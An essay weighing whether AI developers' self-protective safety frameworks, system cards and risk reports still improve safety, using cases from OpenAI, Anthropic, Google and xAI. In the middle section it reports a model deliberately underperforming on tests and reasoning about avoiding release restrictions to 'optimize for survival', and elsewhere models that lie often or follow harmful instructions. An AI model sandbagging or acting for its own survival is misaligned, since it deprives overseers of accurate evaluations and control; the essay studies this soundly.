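# Do AI safety reviews written for self-protection still make AI safer?

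## What developers publish and why it can be called self-protective

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, regularly publish documents about how dangerous those models might be and what they are doing about it. In 2023 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed that companies publish safety policies, and Anthropic issued the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such policies, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's comparison of the policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

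The documents also serve the companies that write them. A developer facing a lawsuit, a regulator or a hostile reporter can cite its published tests and safeguards as evidence that it took care. Some critics conclude that the documents mostly protect the company. Defenders reply that a company can write something to protect itself and still end up with a safer product, or at least a better-informed public. Judging between these views requires knowing what the documents are and who controls them.

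### Framework, system card and risk report

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger required safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. In the strictest frameworks, the developer makes an if-then commitment to have named safeguards in place or stop work if a model reaches a threshold. METR found capability thresholds in nine of twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

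Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. It is the ninth version since 2023, and the company describes it as voluntary. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint some of Anthropic's directors. No regulator or outside evaluator has to approve them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the changes, including a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026.

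A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model, giving test results, known risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, dated February 5, 2026, is typical. OpenAI's staff wrote it and included results from two outside testing organizations. The judgements in it are those of the company's leadership and its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews test results and safeguards.

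A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer gives its overall judgement of the risk its models pose as a group, sometimes including models it has not released. Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Its specialists draft the report, colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders comment on it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval. The board and the Trust receive it afterwards, and have to approve it only when the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

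Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a full-length example of a developer's safety review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company published it on August 14 and covered events up to July 15, a thirty-day lag that is the longest the policy allows. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed Model 2, an internal system it has no plans to release.

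An outside review of part of this report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), followed two months later. The reviewers, working for METR, used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

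### From a test result to a published claim

The GPT-5.3-Codex card lets a reader follow one claim most of the way from the laboratory to the public. The model writes and runs computer code, so the obvious worry was hacking. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "High" threshold for this risk. A model reaches it by removing existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, which means it can automate either a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target or the work of finding and exploiting the kind of software flaw that attackers use.

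OpenAI measured that indirectly. It looked at past attacks that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It then chose a benchmark for each skill and set a passing mark. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the new model did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On a set of web applications with real flaws, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for its predecessor, though technical problems limited OpenAI to 34 of the 40 challenges. It improved clearly on simulated computer networks, completing 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8. The new model passed all three marks, which no earlier model had done.

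Although the model passed, OpenAI described success on all three benchmarks as necessary but not sufficient for the High level. The simulated networks lacked the active defenders and clutter of real ones. Irregular, an outside security firm that tested a near-final version, reported an 86% success rate on simulated network attacks, but the model solved none of the challenges in the firm's test of longer, multi-stage operations.

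OpenAI decided to treat the model as High anyway because it could not rule out the possibility, and the framework then required safeguards. The company trained the model to refuse destructive requests, monitored conversations, tracked risky accounts over time, and asked frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity. Staff described these measures in an internal Safeguards Report, which the Safety Advisory Group used in finding that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI gave the public a summary that left out details it judged unsuitable for disclosure, such as information useful to attackers.

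OpenAI's quotable statement that it "cannot rule out" a High level of cyber capability results from a series of choices about which skills matter, which benchmarks represent them, where to set the threshold and how much of the safeguards file to publish. The statement also protects the company whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous, since OpenAI can say either that it gave warning or that it was careful. Yet the same decision put real restrictions on some customers.

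### What the law requires

For the first two years all of this was voluntary. Legislators then borrowed from it: GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from a research centre on AI governance, describes the company frameworks as a foundation for the California, New York and European rules. The duties to publish, as of December 2026, are these:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, obliges a large developer of frontier models to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, with a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, which makes some form of system card compulsory.
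- New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on January 1, 2027.
- The EU AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. A company may sign the Code of Practice, which is voluntary, as a way of showing that it meets them. Signatories promise, among other things, to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. Their frameworks and model reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, and they publish summaries where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

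Periodic public risk reports like Anthropic's go beyond what California requires, and publishing them is still the company's choice. The same is true of most of what a system card contains beyond the required summaries.

A developer's voluntary safety policy and its legally required framework can also be separate documents. Anthropic says that its Responsible Scaling Policy may serve some regulatory requirements, but that it addresses SB 53's definitions and thresholds in separate compliance frameworks. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, considers the compliance framework weaker than the policy and says it has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports this criticism as part of a longer dispute between Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive. If Calvin is right, a reader who mistakes the well-known policy for the legally binding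 one will overestimate what Anthropic is required to do.

### What makes a document self-protective

Developers have a lot to protect. *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in a share offering on November 19, 2026, and that AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control of their systems. The center is not a neutral source, since it organized a public statement against Anthropic's risk-taking the day before the offering. But Anthropic's own filing also warned investors that incidents in which its models manipulate people could bring lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny or damage to its reputation, whether or not anyone is harmed, according to *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja* ("From biological weapons to blackmail"), by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber.

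From here on, "self-protective documentation" means safety documents that a developer produces at least partly to defend itself against blame, liability or regulation. Several features of the documents developers publish fit this description.

Developers' safety reviews show that the company followed a process. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, and its policy limits that review to procedure and excludes "substantive outcomes". The company's self-assessment of October 2024 also dealt with compliance. It listed several places where Anthropic had fallen short of its first policy, including a round of tests that finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The delay matters little for safety, but the weak methods could matter a lot because a poorly run test can miss a dangerous capability.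 Anthropic judged, without outside involvement, that all the lapses posed minimal risk.

The documents are also easy to cite. A company's lawyers can show a court or regulator a framework's numbered sections or a card's tables, and its press office can use them to answer reporters. But an opposing lawyer can quote the same pages, so a cautious company has a reason to keep its promises vague.

Anthropic's control over what its risk reports disclose is probably the feature that matters most. The company may remove material from the published version to comply with the law, to protect public safety or privacy, or to protect trade secrets and "other confidential business information", and its policy allows for other reasons too. Full outside review is automatic only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions would keep a reader from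 judging the conclusions. Anthropic's own officers, board or Trust decide whether both conditions hold. The Trust can still require an outside review of all or part of any report, but that review may be private. Anthropic also commits to disclosing that each redaction exists and to showing the complete report to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version misled.

Developers also control how the argument is structured. Anthropic wrote that its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, "argues" that the risk is very low but not negligible. The misalignment section of the August report consists of eight numbered claims, most of them that some danger is unlikely or that existing measures would probably contain it. A section on the argument's limitations follows. Engineers in other industries write safety cases in much the same way, and an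 explicit argument helps critics because they can attack it step by step. But its author, like an advocate, has chosen the conclusion before anyone reads the argument.

### Motive, effect and three kinds of improvement

None of these features proves why anyone wrote the documents. Large companies rarely have a single motive, and the researcher who runs a test may want something different from the lawyer who edits the write-up. The motive may not matter much for safety. A restaurant may log its fridge temperatures only to satisfy an inspector, and the food may keep better as a result. Or the staff may write down a good number and leave the door open. The motive is the same in both cases, so finding out whether the log helps requires checking the fridge.

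The August risk report contains one such case. Anthropic uses classifiers, automatic filters that block conversations about making biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the company admitted in the report that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on 133 million chats with contractors. A company that cared only about looking good would have preferred to leave this out, but one about to sell shares might have had strong legal reasons to include it. Readers learned of the failure whatever the motive. But the gap ended in April, four months before the report came out, so publishing it cannot have led to the fix. At most, the internal work of assessing risk might have helped someone notice the problem.

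In that example, "improve safety" could mean two different things. One is that the developer acts more safely, by testing more, strengthening safeguards or delaying a release. Anthropic claims this kind of effect when it calls its earlier policy a successful "forcing function", meaning that public goals pushed the company to do work it would otherwise have set aside for commercial priorities. Outsiders can seldom test this claim because they rarely know what the company would have done without the policy.

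The other is that regulators, researchers, customers and reporters may learn something they can act on, even if the developer changes nothing. For example, anyone reading the GPT-5.3-Codex card can catch a very small error. OpenAI credits an older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in the text with solving a network scenario called Leaked Token, but the results table lists the pass under GPT-5.2-Codex, and the overall pass rates agree with the table. Checking the scores themselves would require access to the scenarios, which OpenAI built. The card also includes findings unfavourable to OpenAI. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on science questions and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release.

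Improvement could also mean higher standards across the industry, if one developer's document leads competitors to test more or strengthen their safeguards. This could happen even if the first company to publish changed nothing, but publication by every company wouldn't guarantee it. METR's count of twelve frameworks is good evidence that the documents spread from company to company, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards spread with them.

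## The case that defensive documents still improve safety

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop "responsible scaling policies", the original name for safety frameworks. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy released in February 2026. He is therefore defending his own work, but he explains unusually clearly what the policies were for, and his explanation doesn't depend on companies having good motives.

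Karnofsky names three goals. The first was to create forcing functions by having companies publicly tie each dangerous ability to a safeguard. The second was to try out practices that legislators could later require. The third was to bring companies and outsiders closer to agreement on which abilities are dangerous, how they might lead to harm and what would reduce the risk.

Karnofsky argues that none of these goals needs an ironclad commitment. A company may work hard to meet a standard that it is free to drop, and a legislator can copy a practice from a company that later abandons it. He says a large voluntary pause was never a core goal, though many critics thought it was and called it unrealistic. METR's original proposal allowed for an escape clause, which lets a developer relax a commitment, usually because competitors have not made the same one. A developer that used the clause would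 have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

Defenders argue that these documents improve safety in three ways. A company that breaks a published promise is embarrassed, outsiders can dispute the claims it publishes, and rivals and legislators can see from its published practices what is feasible. All three depend on people reacting to the document, many of them outside the company, so defenders worry less than critics do about why it was written.

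### Promises and embarrassment

Suppose a developer publishes an if-then commitment: if its models reach a certain capability threshold, it will have certain safeguards in place. Reporters, customers and the company's own staff now know the standard. As new models get closer to the threshold, managers can see that they will soon need either the safeguards or an awkward public explanation. They move people and money to the safeguards because that is less unpleasant.

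A self-protective motive can strengthen this pressure. A company that wrote its policy to impress regulators loses their good opinion if it visibly breaks the policy, whereas a company that cared only about safety might ignore a missed deadline it thought harmless.

The argument holds only if outsiders can see when a developer breaks its promise and the developer suffers for it. If a developer promises "appropriate" safeguards, nobody can show that it fell short. If it can quietly lower the standard just before missing it, it may avoid embarrassment. The standard also has to be achievable. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with stronger defences against misuse of its models, but says the policy's most ambitious security goals were too remote to create much urgency. He also warns that staff who find a rule unreasonable will try to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. So a promise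 probably does the most good when it requires more than the company would otherwise do, but not so much more that people stop trying.

### Claims that outsiders can contradict

When a developer publishes its reasons for thinking a model safe, outsiders can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. They can ask a test's designers how they interpret the scores, and look for other explanations for good behavior, such as the model recognizing that it was being tested. If they raise an objection, the company has to answer it, fix the problem or be seen ignoring it, and everyone else can adjust how much they trust the next document.

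Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 gave readers this kind of material by including Apollo Research's advice against deploying an early version of the model, either publicly or inside the company. Anthropic wrote that the findings largely matched its own, and attributed most of the problem to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, which Anthropic had not yet corrected. A reader could then ask whether the released version still had the fault, and whether anyone outside the company had checked.

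Employees may be the most important readers of defensive safety documents. If a developer ever builds an AI system that escapes its control, most of the people who worked on it may have sincerely believed it was safe, based on evidence that a hostile reader would have found weak. Employees who believe this have little reason to seek out hostile readers, but a published safety argument can attract such readers, and their criticism can reach the people who make decisions about the system.

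On this view, even a shoddy system card is better than none, because critics can point to its missing tests and weak inferences instead of having to guess. Their criticism also helps regulators and customers decide how far to rely on the card, even if the company never improves it. But if critics attack a careless card more fiercely than a competitor's silence, they give both companies a reason to disclose less.

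One weakness in this argument is that a misleading card may reassure readers who would have been cautious if they had seen no safety evidence. A bad card is better than no card only if readers treat it as a claim by an interested party, it contains enough detail for a skilled person to test, and that person has time to test it before the model is widely used.

The conditions may get worse just when the documents matter most. Developers are more tempted to mislead as the danger grows, because admitting to a large risk might lead a government to stop their work, while admitting to a small one does them little harm. AI companies are also likely to guard their research methods more closely as competition increases, which would leave outsiders with less to check. Developers' good conduct while they believed the risks were low is therefore limited evidence of what they would publish if they believed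 the risks were high.

### Practices that others can copy

A company's claim that a safeguard is impossible or ruinously expensive is harder to defend once a competitor has adopted it and stayed in business. For example, OpenAI checks the identity of some GPT-5.3-Codex users. Another developer can still argue that such checks are a bad idea, but it can no longer easily argue that customers would never accept them.

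Legislators benefit in the same way. Few of them could design a test for dangerous hacking ability from scratch. They can more easily write a law based on what several companies already do, and those companies will find it hard to oppose. Karnofsky hoped that voluntary practices would become the legal minimum if the political will to regulate AI was strong, and thought they might be the best protection available if it was weak. The California, New York and European rules have partly fulfilled that hope.

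Copying a company's documented safety practice can improve safety only if the company actually follows the practice and describes it in enough detail to copy. A promise to have good security in two years doesn't show that good security is feasible. Legislators who copy companies get rules that at least some companies already meet, so those rules may raise the worst developer's standards without changing the best developer's.

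### How insincere words can constrain the speaker

Political theorists made a version of this argument long before system cards existed. Jon Elster developed it by studying the assemblies that write constitutions, and called it the civilizing force of hypocrisy. *Deliberation and Constitution Making* (Elster 2012, first printed in 1998) discusses how deliberation among elected delegates can be part of adopting a constitution. Many delegates want to protect their own class or province. But a delegate can hardly tell an audience that he favours a rule because it suits him, so he looks for a principle that supports the same rule. If the principle fits his interests too neatly, people will be suspicious, and he may have to give something up to be believed. His opponents can also hold him to the principle later, when it works against him.

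Elster's favourite comparison is between Philadelphia in 1787 and Paris in 1789. The American delegates met in secret, and James Madison's notes record both hard bargaining and some very good discussion. The French delegates met in public and always spoke of the general interest. The radicals among them insisted on roll calls so that members or spectators could identify their opponents and circulate the names in Paris, and many delegates voted against their convictions out of fear.

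The French case supports the claim that an audience can change how people behave, but it gives little reason to think they will behave better. Elster preferred a mixture of private committees and public debates, and he thought Spain had come closer to the right balance in 1978.

An AI developer would be constrained by the reasons it has given before. If a later model matched GPT-5.3-Codex's results and OpenAI demanded firm proof of danger before adding safeguards, critics could ask why "cannot rule out" was no longer enough. The question would be just as awkward if OpenAI had chosen the original wording for legal reasons. But this works only if somebody remembers the old wording and the company cares about the answer. The constraint is also weaker than in Paris, because a developer usually decides in private, though it argues in public.

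Publicity can also lead people to keep honest discussion off the record. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, civil servants who know that citizens can request their documents may behave better, but they may also hide the worst of what they do, for instance by talking about it instead of writing it down. Pitseys's *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity* uses Belgium's state reform negotiations of 2010 and 2011 to examine similar dangers, including conformism and playing to the crowd, but still concludes that publicity is justified. In an AI company, a researcher might similarly stop recording doubts because they could end up in a system card or a lawsuit, which would leave the company itself less well informed.

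Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued in 2013 that when companies describe themselves as greener or fairer than they are, as they often do, the claims can help them improve. Critics call this hypocrisy, but the three scholars called some of it "aspirational talk". Announcing an ideal can change what employees and customers expect, and the company may then move towards it. If the public punished every gap between words and conduct, companies would learn to describe only what they already did, and nobody could press them to do more.

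Much of a safety framework is aspirational, since it describes safeguards for models that do not exist yet. These aspirations can improve safety if people treat the gap between them and actual practice as work still to be done. If people get used to the gap, the company gets credit for the ideal and has no reason to pursue it.

### The evidence from human rights treaties

These theories are hard to test on AI companies, whose frameworks are few and recent, but human rights treaties have a much longer record. Many governments signed them with no intention of changing, which makes the treaties a good test of whether empty promises can do any good. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2009) calls some of these governments strategic ratifiers, which sign to avoid criticism and accept the risk that compliance will hurt them later. Some of the companies that signed up in Seoul in 2024 may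 have done the same.

In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World: The Paradox of Empty Promises* (2005), Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui examined 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They scored each state every year on a five-point scale for murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, using reports by the US State Department and, secondarily, Amnesty International. They also counted how many of six main UN treaties each state had ratified. To measure how closely a state was connected to international civil society, they counted the international non-governmental organizations that had members among its citizens.

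They used ordered probit, a statistical method for outcomes that fall into ranked categories, to estimate how each factor related to repression. The calculation allowed for a country's wealth, trade, population, level of democracy and past repression. States that had ratified more treaties did not treat people better, and in the main analysis they treated them worse. States with more links to international organizations treated people better. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's estimates for an otherwise average autocracy show the size of both effects:

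| Links to international organizations | Chance of widespread repression, no treaties ratified | Chance of widespread repression, all six ratified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 46% |
| Strong | 24% | 37% |

The pattern for democracies was similar, at lower levels of repression.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui explained the two results together. Signing made a government look respectable, and the treaties provided no way to punish it afterwards. But because so many governments ratified them, human rights also became a standard that was hard to reject openly, and activists used that standard to shame governments. In Chile, for instance, local campaigners worked with Amnesty International to publicize the disappearances their government was responsible for.

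This is the best evidence for the defenders, but it supports them less than the word "paradox" suggests. In the table, an autocracy with six treaties and strong links has a 37% chance of widespread repression, compared with 32% for one with neither, so strong links do not make up for the treaties. More importantly, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui estimated the effects of treaties and links separately. They did not test whether links helped more in countries that had ratified, as one would expect if activists were using a government's own signature against it. They thought the pressure worked whether or not a government had signed. Their results are therefore better evidence for active watchdogs than for documents. Countries whose citizens join many international organizations may also differ in ways that the calculation missed.

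The harmful effect of treaties is uncertain too. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui controlled for differences between years, the effect became too small to distinguish from zero, while the benefit of international links remained. They also could not tell whether ratification encouraged repression or failed to stop governments that were already becoming more repressive.

Fariss later challenged the measurements in *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights* (2017), arguing that monitors had become stricter over time, so a government could improve and still get the same score. After he adjusted for this, states that ratified treaties respected human rights more than states that did not. Describing an earlier study by Fariss, The Journalist's Resource explains that monitors came to look harder for abuse, search more places and count more acts as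 abuse. In that study, Fariss concluded that the torture convention was not merely cover for abusers, but he left open whether it had improved governments' conduct or whether better-behaved governments had been more willing to sign.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had compared the State Department's coverage of torture before and after ratification of the torture convention, using a random sample of 15 states. They saw no systematic increase, but in their own figures the coverage was longer three years after ratification than three years before it in 11 of the 14 states that had ratified. Longer reports need not mean lower scores, but they fit Fariss's account. Anyone who judges AI companies by the number of problems on record will face the same difficulty, because better testing also finds more problems.

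### What the comparison needs

The treaty evidence carries over to AI developers only if outsiders can learn how a developer behaves without relying on its own account. Human rights groups can interview torture victims, their families and witnesses. Anyone with access can test a released AI model, but outsiders cannot easily examine a model that a company uses only internally, or check how well the company guards its systems against theft. Most of the most serious risks also concern events that have not happened, so there are no victims to interview.

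The outsiders would also need some power over the company. Governments feared losing their standing with other governments. A developer might fear losing customers, investors or researchers, or provoking a new law. Publishing a safety promise does not determine who would react if the developer broke it, or how strongly.

The documents would also have to add to that power. If a reporter could have exposed the same failure and caused the same outcry without a safety framework, the framework deserves no credit. Good evidence for the defenders would be a case where a critic quoted a company's own threshold or earlier reasoning and the company changed course because of it.

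Two differences between treaties and frameworks make the comparison harder. An AI developer usually writes its own framework and can change it, whereas a government that signs the torture convention accepts a shared text that it cannot rewrite alone. Human rights campaigners also had decades to build a common standard out of governments' empty promises, and AI safety campaigners may have less time. Karnofsky wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next, more dangerous thresholds within two years.

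## The case that they protect the developer and little else

Skeptics accept that embarrassment, criticism and imitation can change how a company behaves. They doubt that these pressures work well when the company writes the document itself, decides what to leave out and can revise it later.

In July 2024, when the oldest safety framework was ten months old, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that such policies on their own "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". As Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, they reasoned that training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and that the investors and computing firms paying for it will not tolerate safety commitments that cut into their returns. Even a company that cares about safety therefore has to behave like any other profit-seeking company to stay at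 the frontier.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause fits the prediction. But Anthropic rewrote its policy and kept publishing it instead of abandoning it. Skeptics need to explain why a company would keep working on a document that doesn't constrain it. Sociologists offered an answer long before AI companies existed.

### Rules that are useful even when nobody follows them

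Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organizations have so many official rules and programs that people inside them often ignore. They argued that organizations adopt rules because courts, insurers, funders and the public expect them, as well as to coordinate complicated work, which was the usual explanation. Having the expected rules lets an organization account for itself in terms that others accept, so fewer people question its conduct. Without them, it looks negligent even if it performs well.

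A building's owner needs No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. Similarly, a company commissions an economic forecast even though perhaps nobody reads or believes it. The forecast reassures investors, and if the plan fails, managers can use it to show that they decided prudently. Skeptics think a risk report does much the same for an AI developer.

Following the expected rules strictly can get in the way of the work, but dropping them damages the organization's reputation. Meyer and Rowan thought many organizations avoid this choice by decoupling, which means letting what people do differ from what the rules require. Managers keep goals vague, leave the details to professionals, and avoid inspecting the results too closely. Meyer and Rowan expected this mostly where results are hard to judge. For example, a government can't inspect a high-school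 graduate for defects as easily as it can a car. Judging an AI model's safety is more like judging the graduate, since the failures that matter most may never show up in a test.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In one, policy–practice decoupling, an organization doesn't do what its policy requires. In *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac studied large American companies under pressure in the late 1980s and early 1990s to show that they could control their managers. Many announced plans to buy back their own shares. Some carried the plans out, while others left them largely symbolic.

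xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, provides an AI example. In August 2025 it published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models make statements they have reason to believe are false. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI's justification was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

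Means–ends decoupling, in which an organization follows its policy but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose, is harder to spot because the organization is complying. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit, but a model that lies 49% of the time is hardly easier to control than one that lies 51% of the time. Bromley and Powell considered this kind of gap more common and more serious. They expected such organizations to become more complicated, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their main goals. Anthropic's nine policy versions in under three years could be a sign of this or of a company learning as it goes.

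Defenders can accept all this and still deny that the documents are a sham. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that, under identical pressures, companies' practices departed from their stated policies for different reasons. Where each part of a company responded on its own, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes arose without a plan. Meyer and Rowan also thought that ceremony need not be fraudulent. Employees who believe in the official rules may work hard behind the scenes to put them into practice, and the organization may do better in the long run. The theory shows how a safety framework could be empty while everyone involved acts in good faith, but one has to look at what the developer does to find out whether a particular framework is empty.

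### Leaving out what a critic would need

Skeptics argue that a developer can withhold the material critics would need to contradict its published safety argument, without making a single false statement. It could publish nine reassuring test results and leave out the tenth, or publish a conclusion without the evidence for it. Defenders assume that a published argument gives critics enough material, but critics who look for conflicts between published facts won't find any in a carefully chosen set.

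Google's update to the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model in February 2026 shows how little information outsiders may get about a safety review. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher's organization, the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later said that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. Outsiders could not check the claim about further evaluations without seeing them. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

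Omissions are especially hard to notice in AI because nobody has a complete list of what can go wrong. The essay *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* contrasts AI with nuclear power. Engineers understand how a reactor works and how it can fail, so they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe and show that it is tiny. Nobody understands a large AI model that well. A developer can show that it has dealt with some risks, but showing that the total risk is acceptable is much harder. Someone reading a system card may therefore not know which risks it leaves out.

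The defenders' best reply is that a published framework makes some omissions visible. The Midas Project could ask Google a specific question because Google had said when it would test. The question also led to a second answer that went further than the first, although it didn't provide the evidence. Companies also sometimes publish damaging facts, as Anthropic did about its unfiltered contractor chats.

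Researchers could estimate how much the omissions matter by comparing what a developer published with what later came out through lawsuits, former employees or outside tests. If the later material rarely changed an informed reader's judgement, the skeptics would have a weak case.

### Changing the standard before missing it

The argument from embarrassment depends on a standard staying the same long enough for people to see a company miss it. Skeptics say developers can avoid embarrassment by moving the goalposts when they are about to fall short, either by weakening the written policy or, less obviously, by keeping the wording and reinterpreting it.

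Gallagher argues that when OpenAI decided to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability, its framework also required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to evaluate. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. No independent body could settle the question before the release.

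A developer can also influence whether a model counts as having reached a threshold. Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" under Anthropic's old policy to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But if crossing a threshold would force an expensive delay, the people interpreting a borderline result have a reason to conclude that the model has not crossed it.

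Many frameworks are vague enough that a developer hardly needs to change them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based largely on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to tell whether they kept their commitments. Several also measured their risk relative to competitors, so their standard could fall if their competitors' standards did.

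Defenders reply that a sensible developer has to revise rules it wrote before it understood the technology. A threshold that seemed alarming in 2023 may turn out to be harmless, and a company that stuck to it would waste effort. They can add that critics could challenge OpenAI's reading only because OpenAI had published the text.

Researchers can also check whether companies tend to loosen their rules shortly before they would break them. But timing alone wouldn't settle the dispute, because new evidence about a threshold often arrives just as models approach it, so honest revisions and convenient ones may happen at the same moment. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell them apart unless companies log their changes and give reasons.

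### Readers who depend on the company

Even a complete report and a fixed standard would achieve little if nobody reacted to a failure. Skeptics worry about a captured audience, meaning readers or reviewers who judge the developer less freely because they depend on it for access, money, jobs or information. An external evaluator may want early access to the next model, and a researcher may hope to work at the company. Either could favor the developer without lying, by asking easier questions. This would weaken both of the defenders' main arguments, because omissions would go unchallenged and broken promises would be less embarrassing.

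Meyer and Rowan noticed that outsiders, including accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government bodies, similarly often accepted an organization's credentials and vague goals at face value, because close inspection would have disturbed a stable relationship. Inspection is also awkward for everyone because it implies that people may not be acting competently and in good faith.

The accounting scholar Michael Power made a related criticism of auditing, which he called a ritual of verification. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) linked the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and questioned whether audits could deliver the assurance people wanted. He later observed that auditors, afraid of being sued, hesitate to say publicly whether a company's controls work and have tended to give opinions on its management processes instead. Anthropic's yearly compliance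 review has the same limit. It excludes outcomes, so a company could pass such a review every year with tests that miss the danger.

Defenders can point to critics who are plainly independent of the developers, but those critics worked from public documents. Stelling and colleagues gave the industry's highest-scoring company 34%, and Adler publicly disputed his former employer's reading of its own rules. People who see more than that usually have to agree terms with the developer first, as METR did when it gave Anthropic the right to veto its review. Researchers could test how much such terms matter by asking reviewers with and without them to judge the same evidence.

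### How a safety document could do harm

Some skeptics go further and argue that the documents make AI more dangerous, partly because they can falsely reassure people outside the company. The post *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, written in support of the policies when they were new, said that adopting one should be a reliable signal that a developer will notice when it is too dangerous to continue and will respond appropriately. If a company adopts a policy but won't do this, people may relax when they should be worried. Power (2004) raised a similar concern in *The Risk Management of Everything*, arguing that companies' internal controls can create an unjustified impression that somebody has the risks under control.

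Defenders can answer that the documents often contain alarming information, and that people who never saw a system card would hardly have been cautious and might have relied on the company's advertising. Both sides are guessing about how the documents affect readers. An experiment could show some people a system card and others only the launch announcement, then ask how dangerous they think the model is.

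Skeptics also argue that the documents take the place of regulation. Karnofsky's supporters can count the California, New York and European rules as a success, but Gallagher sees them as a problem because they leave companies to write most of the standards and check their own performance. Meyer and Rowan described how powerful organizations try to turn their own procedures into society's rules, as when car makers tried to influence the legal standards for a satisfactory car and the rules on manufacturer liability. On this view, an AI developer that gets legislators to model the law on its framework has set the standards it will have to meet.

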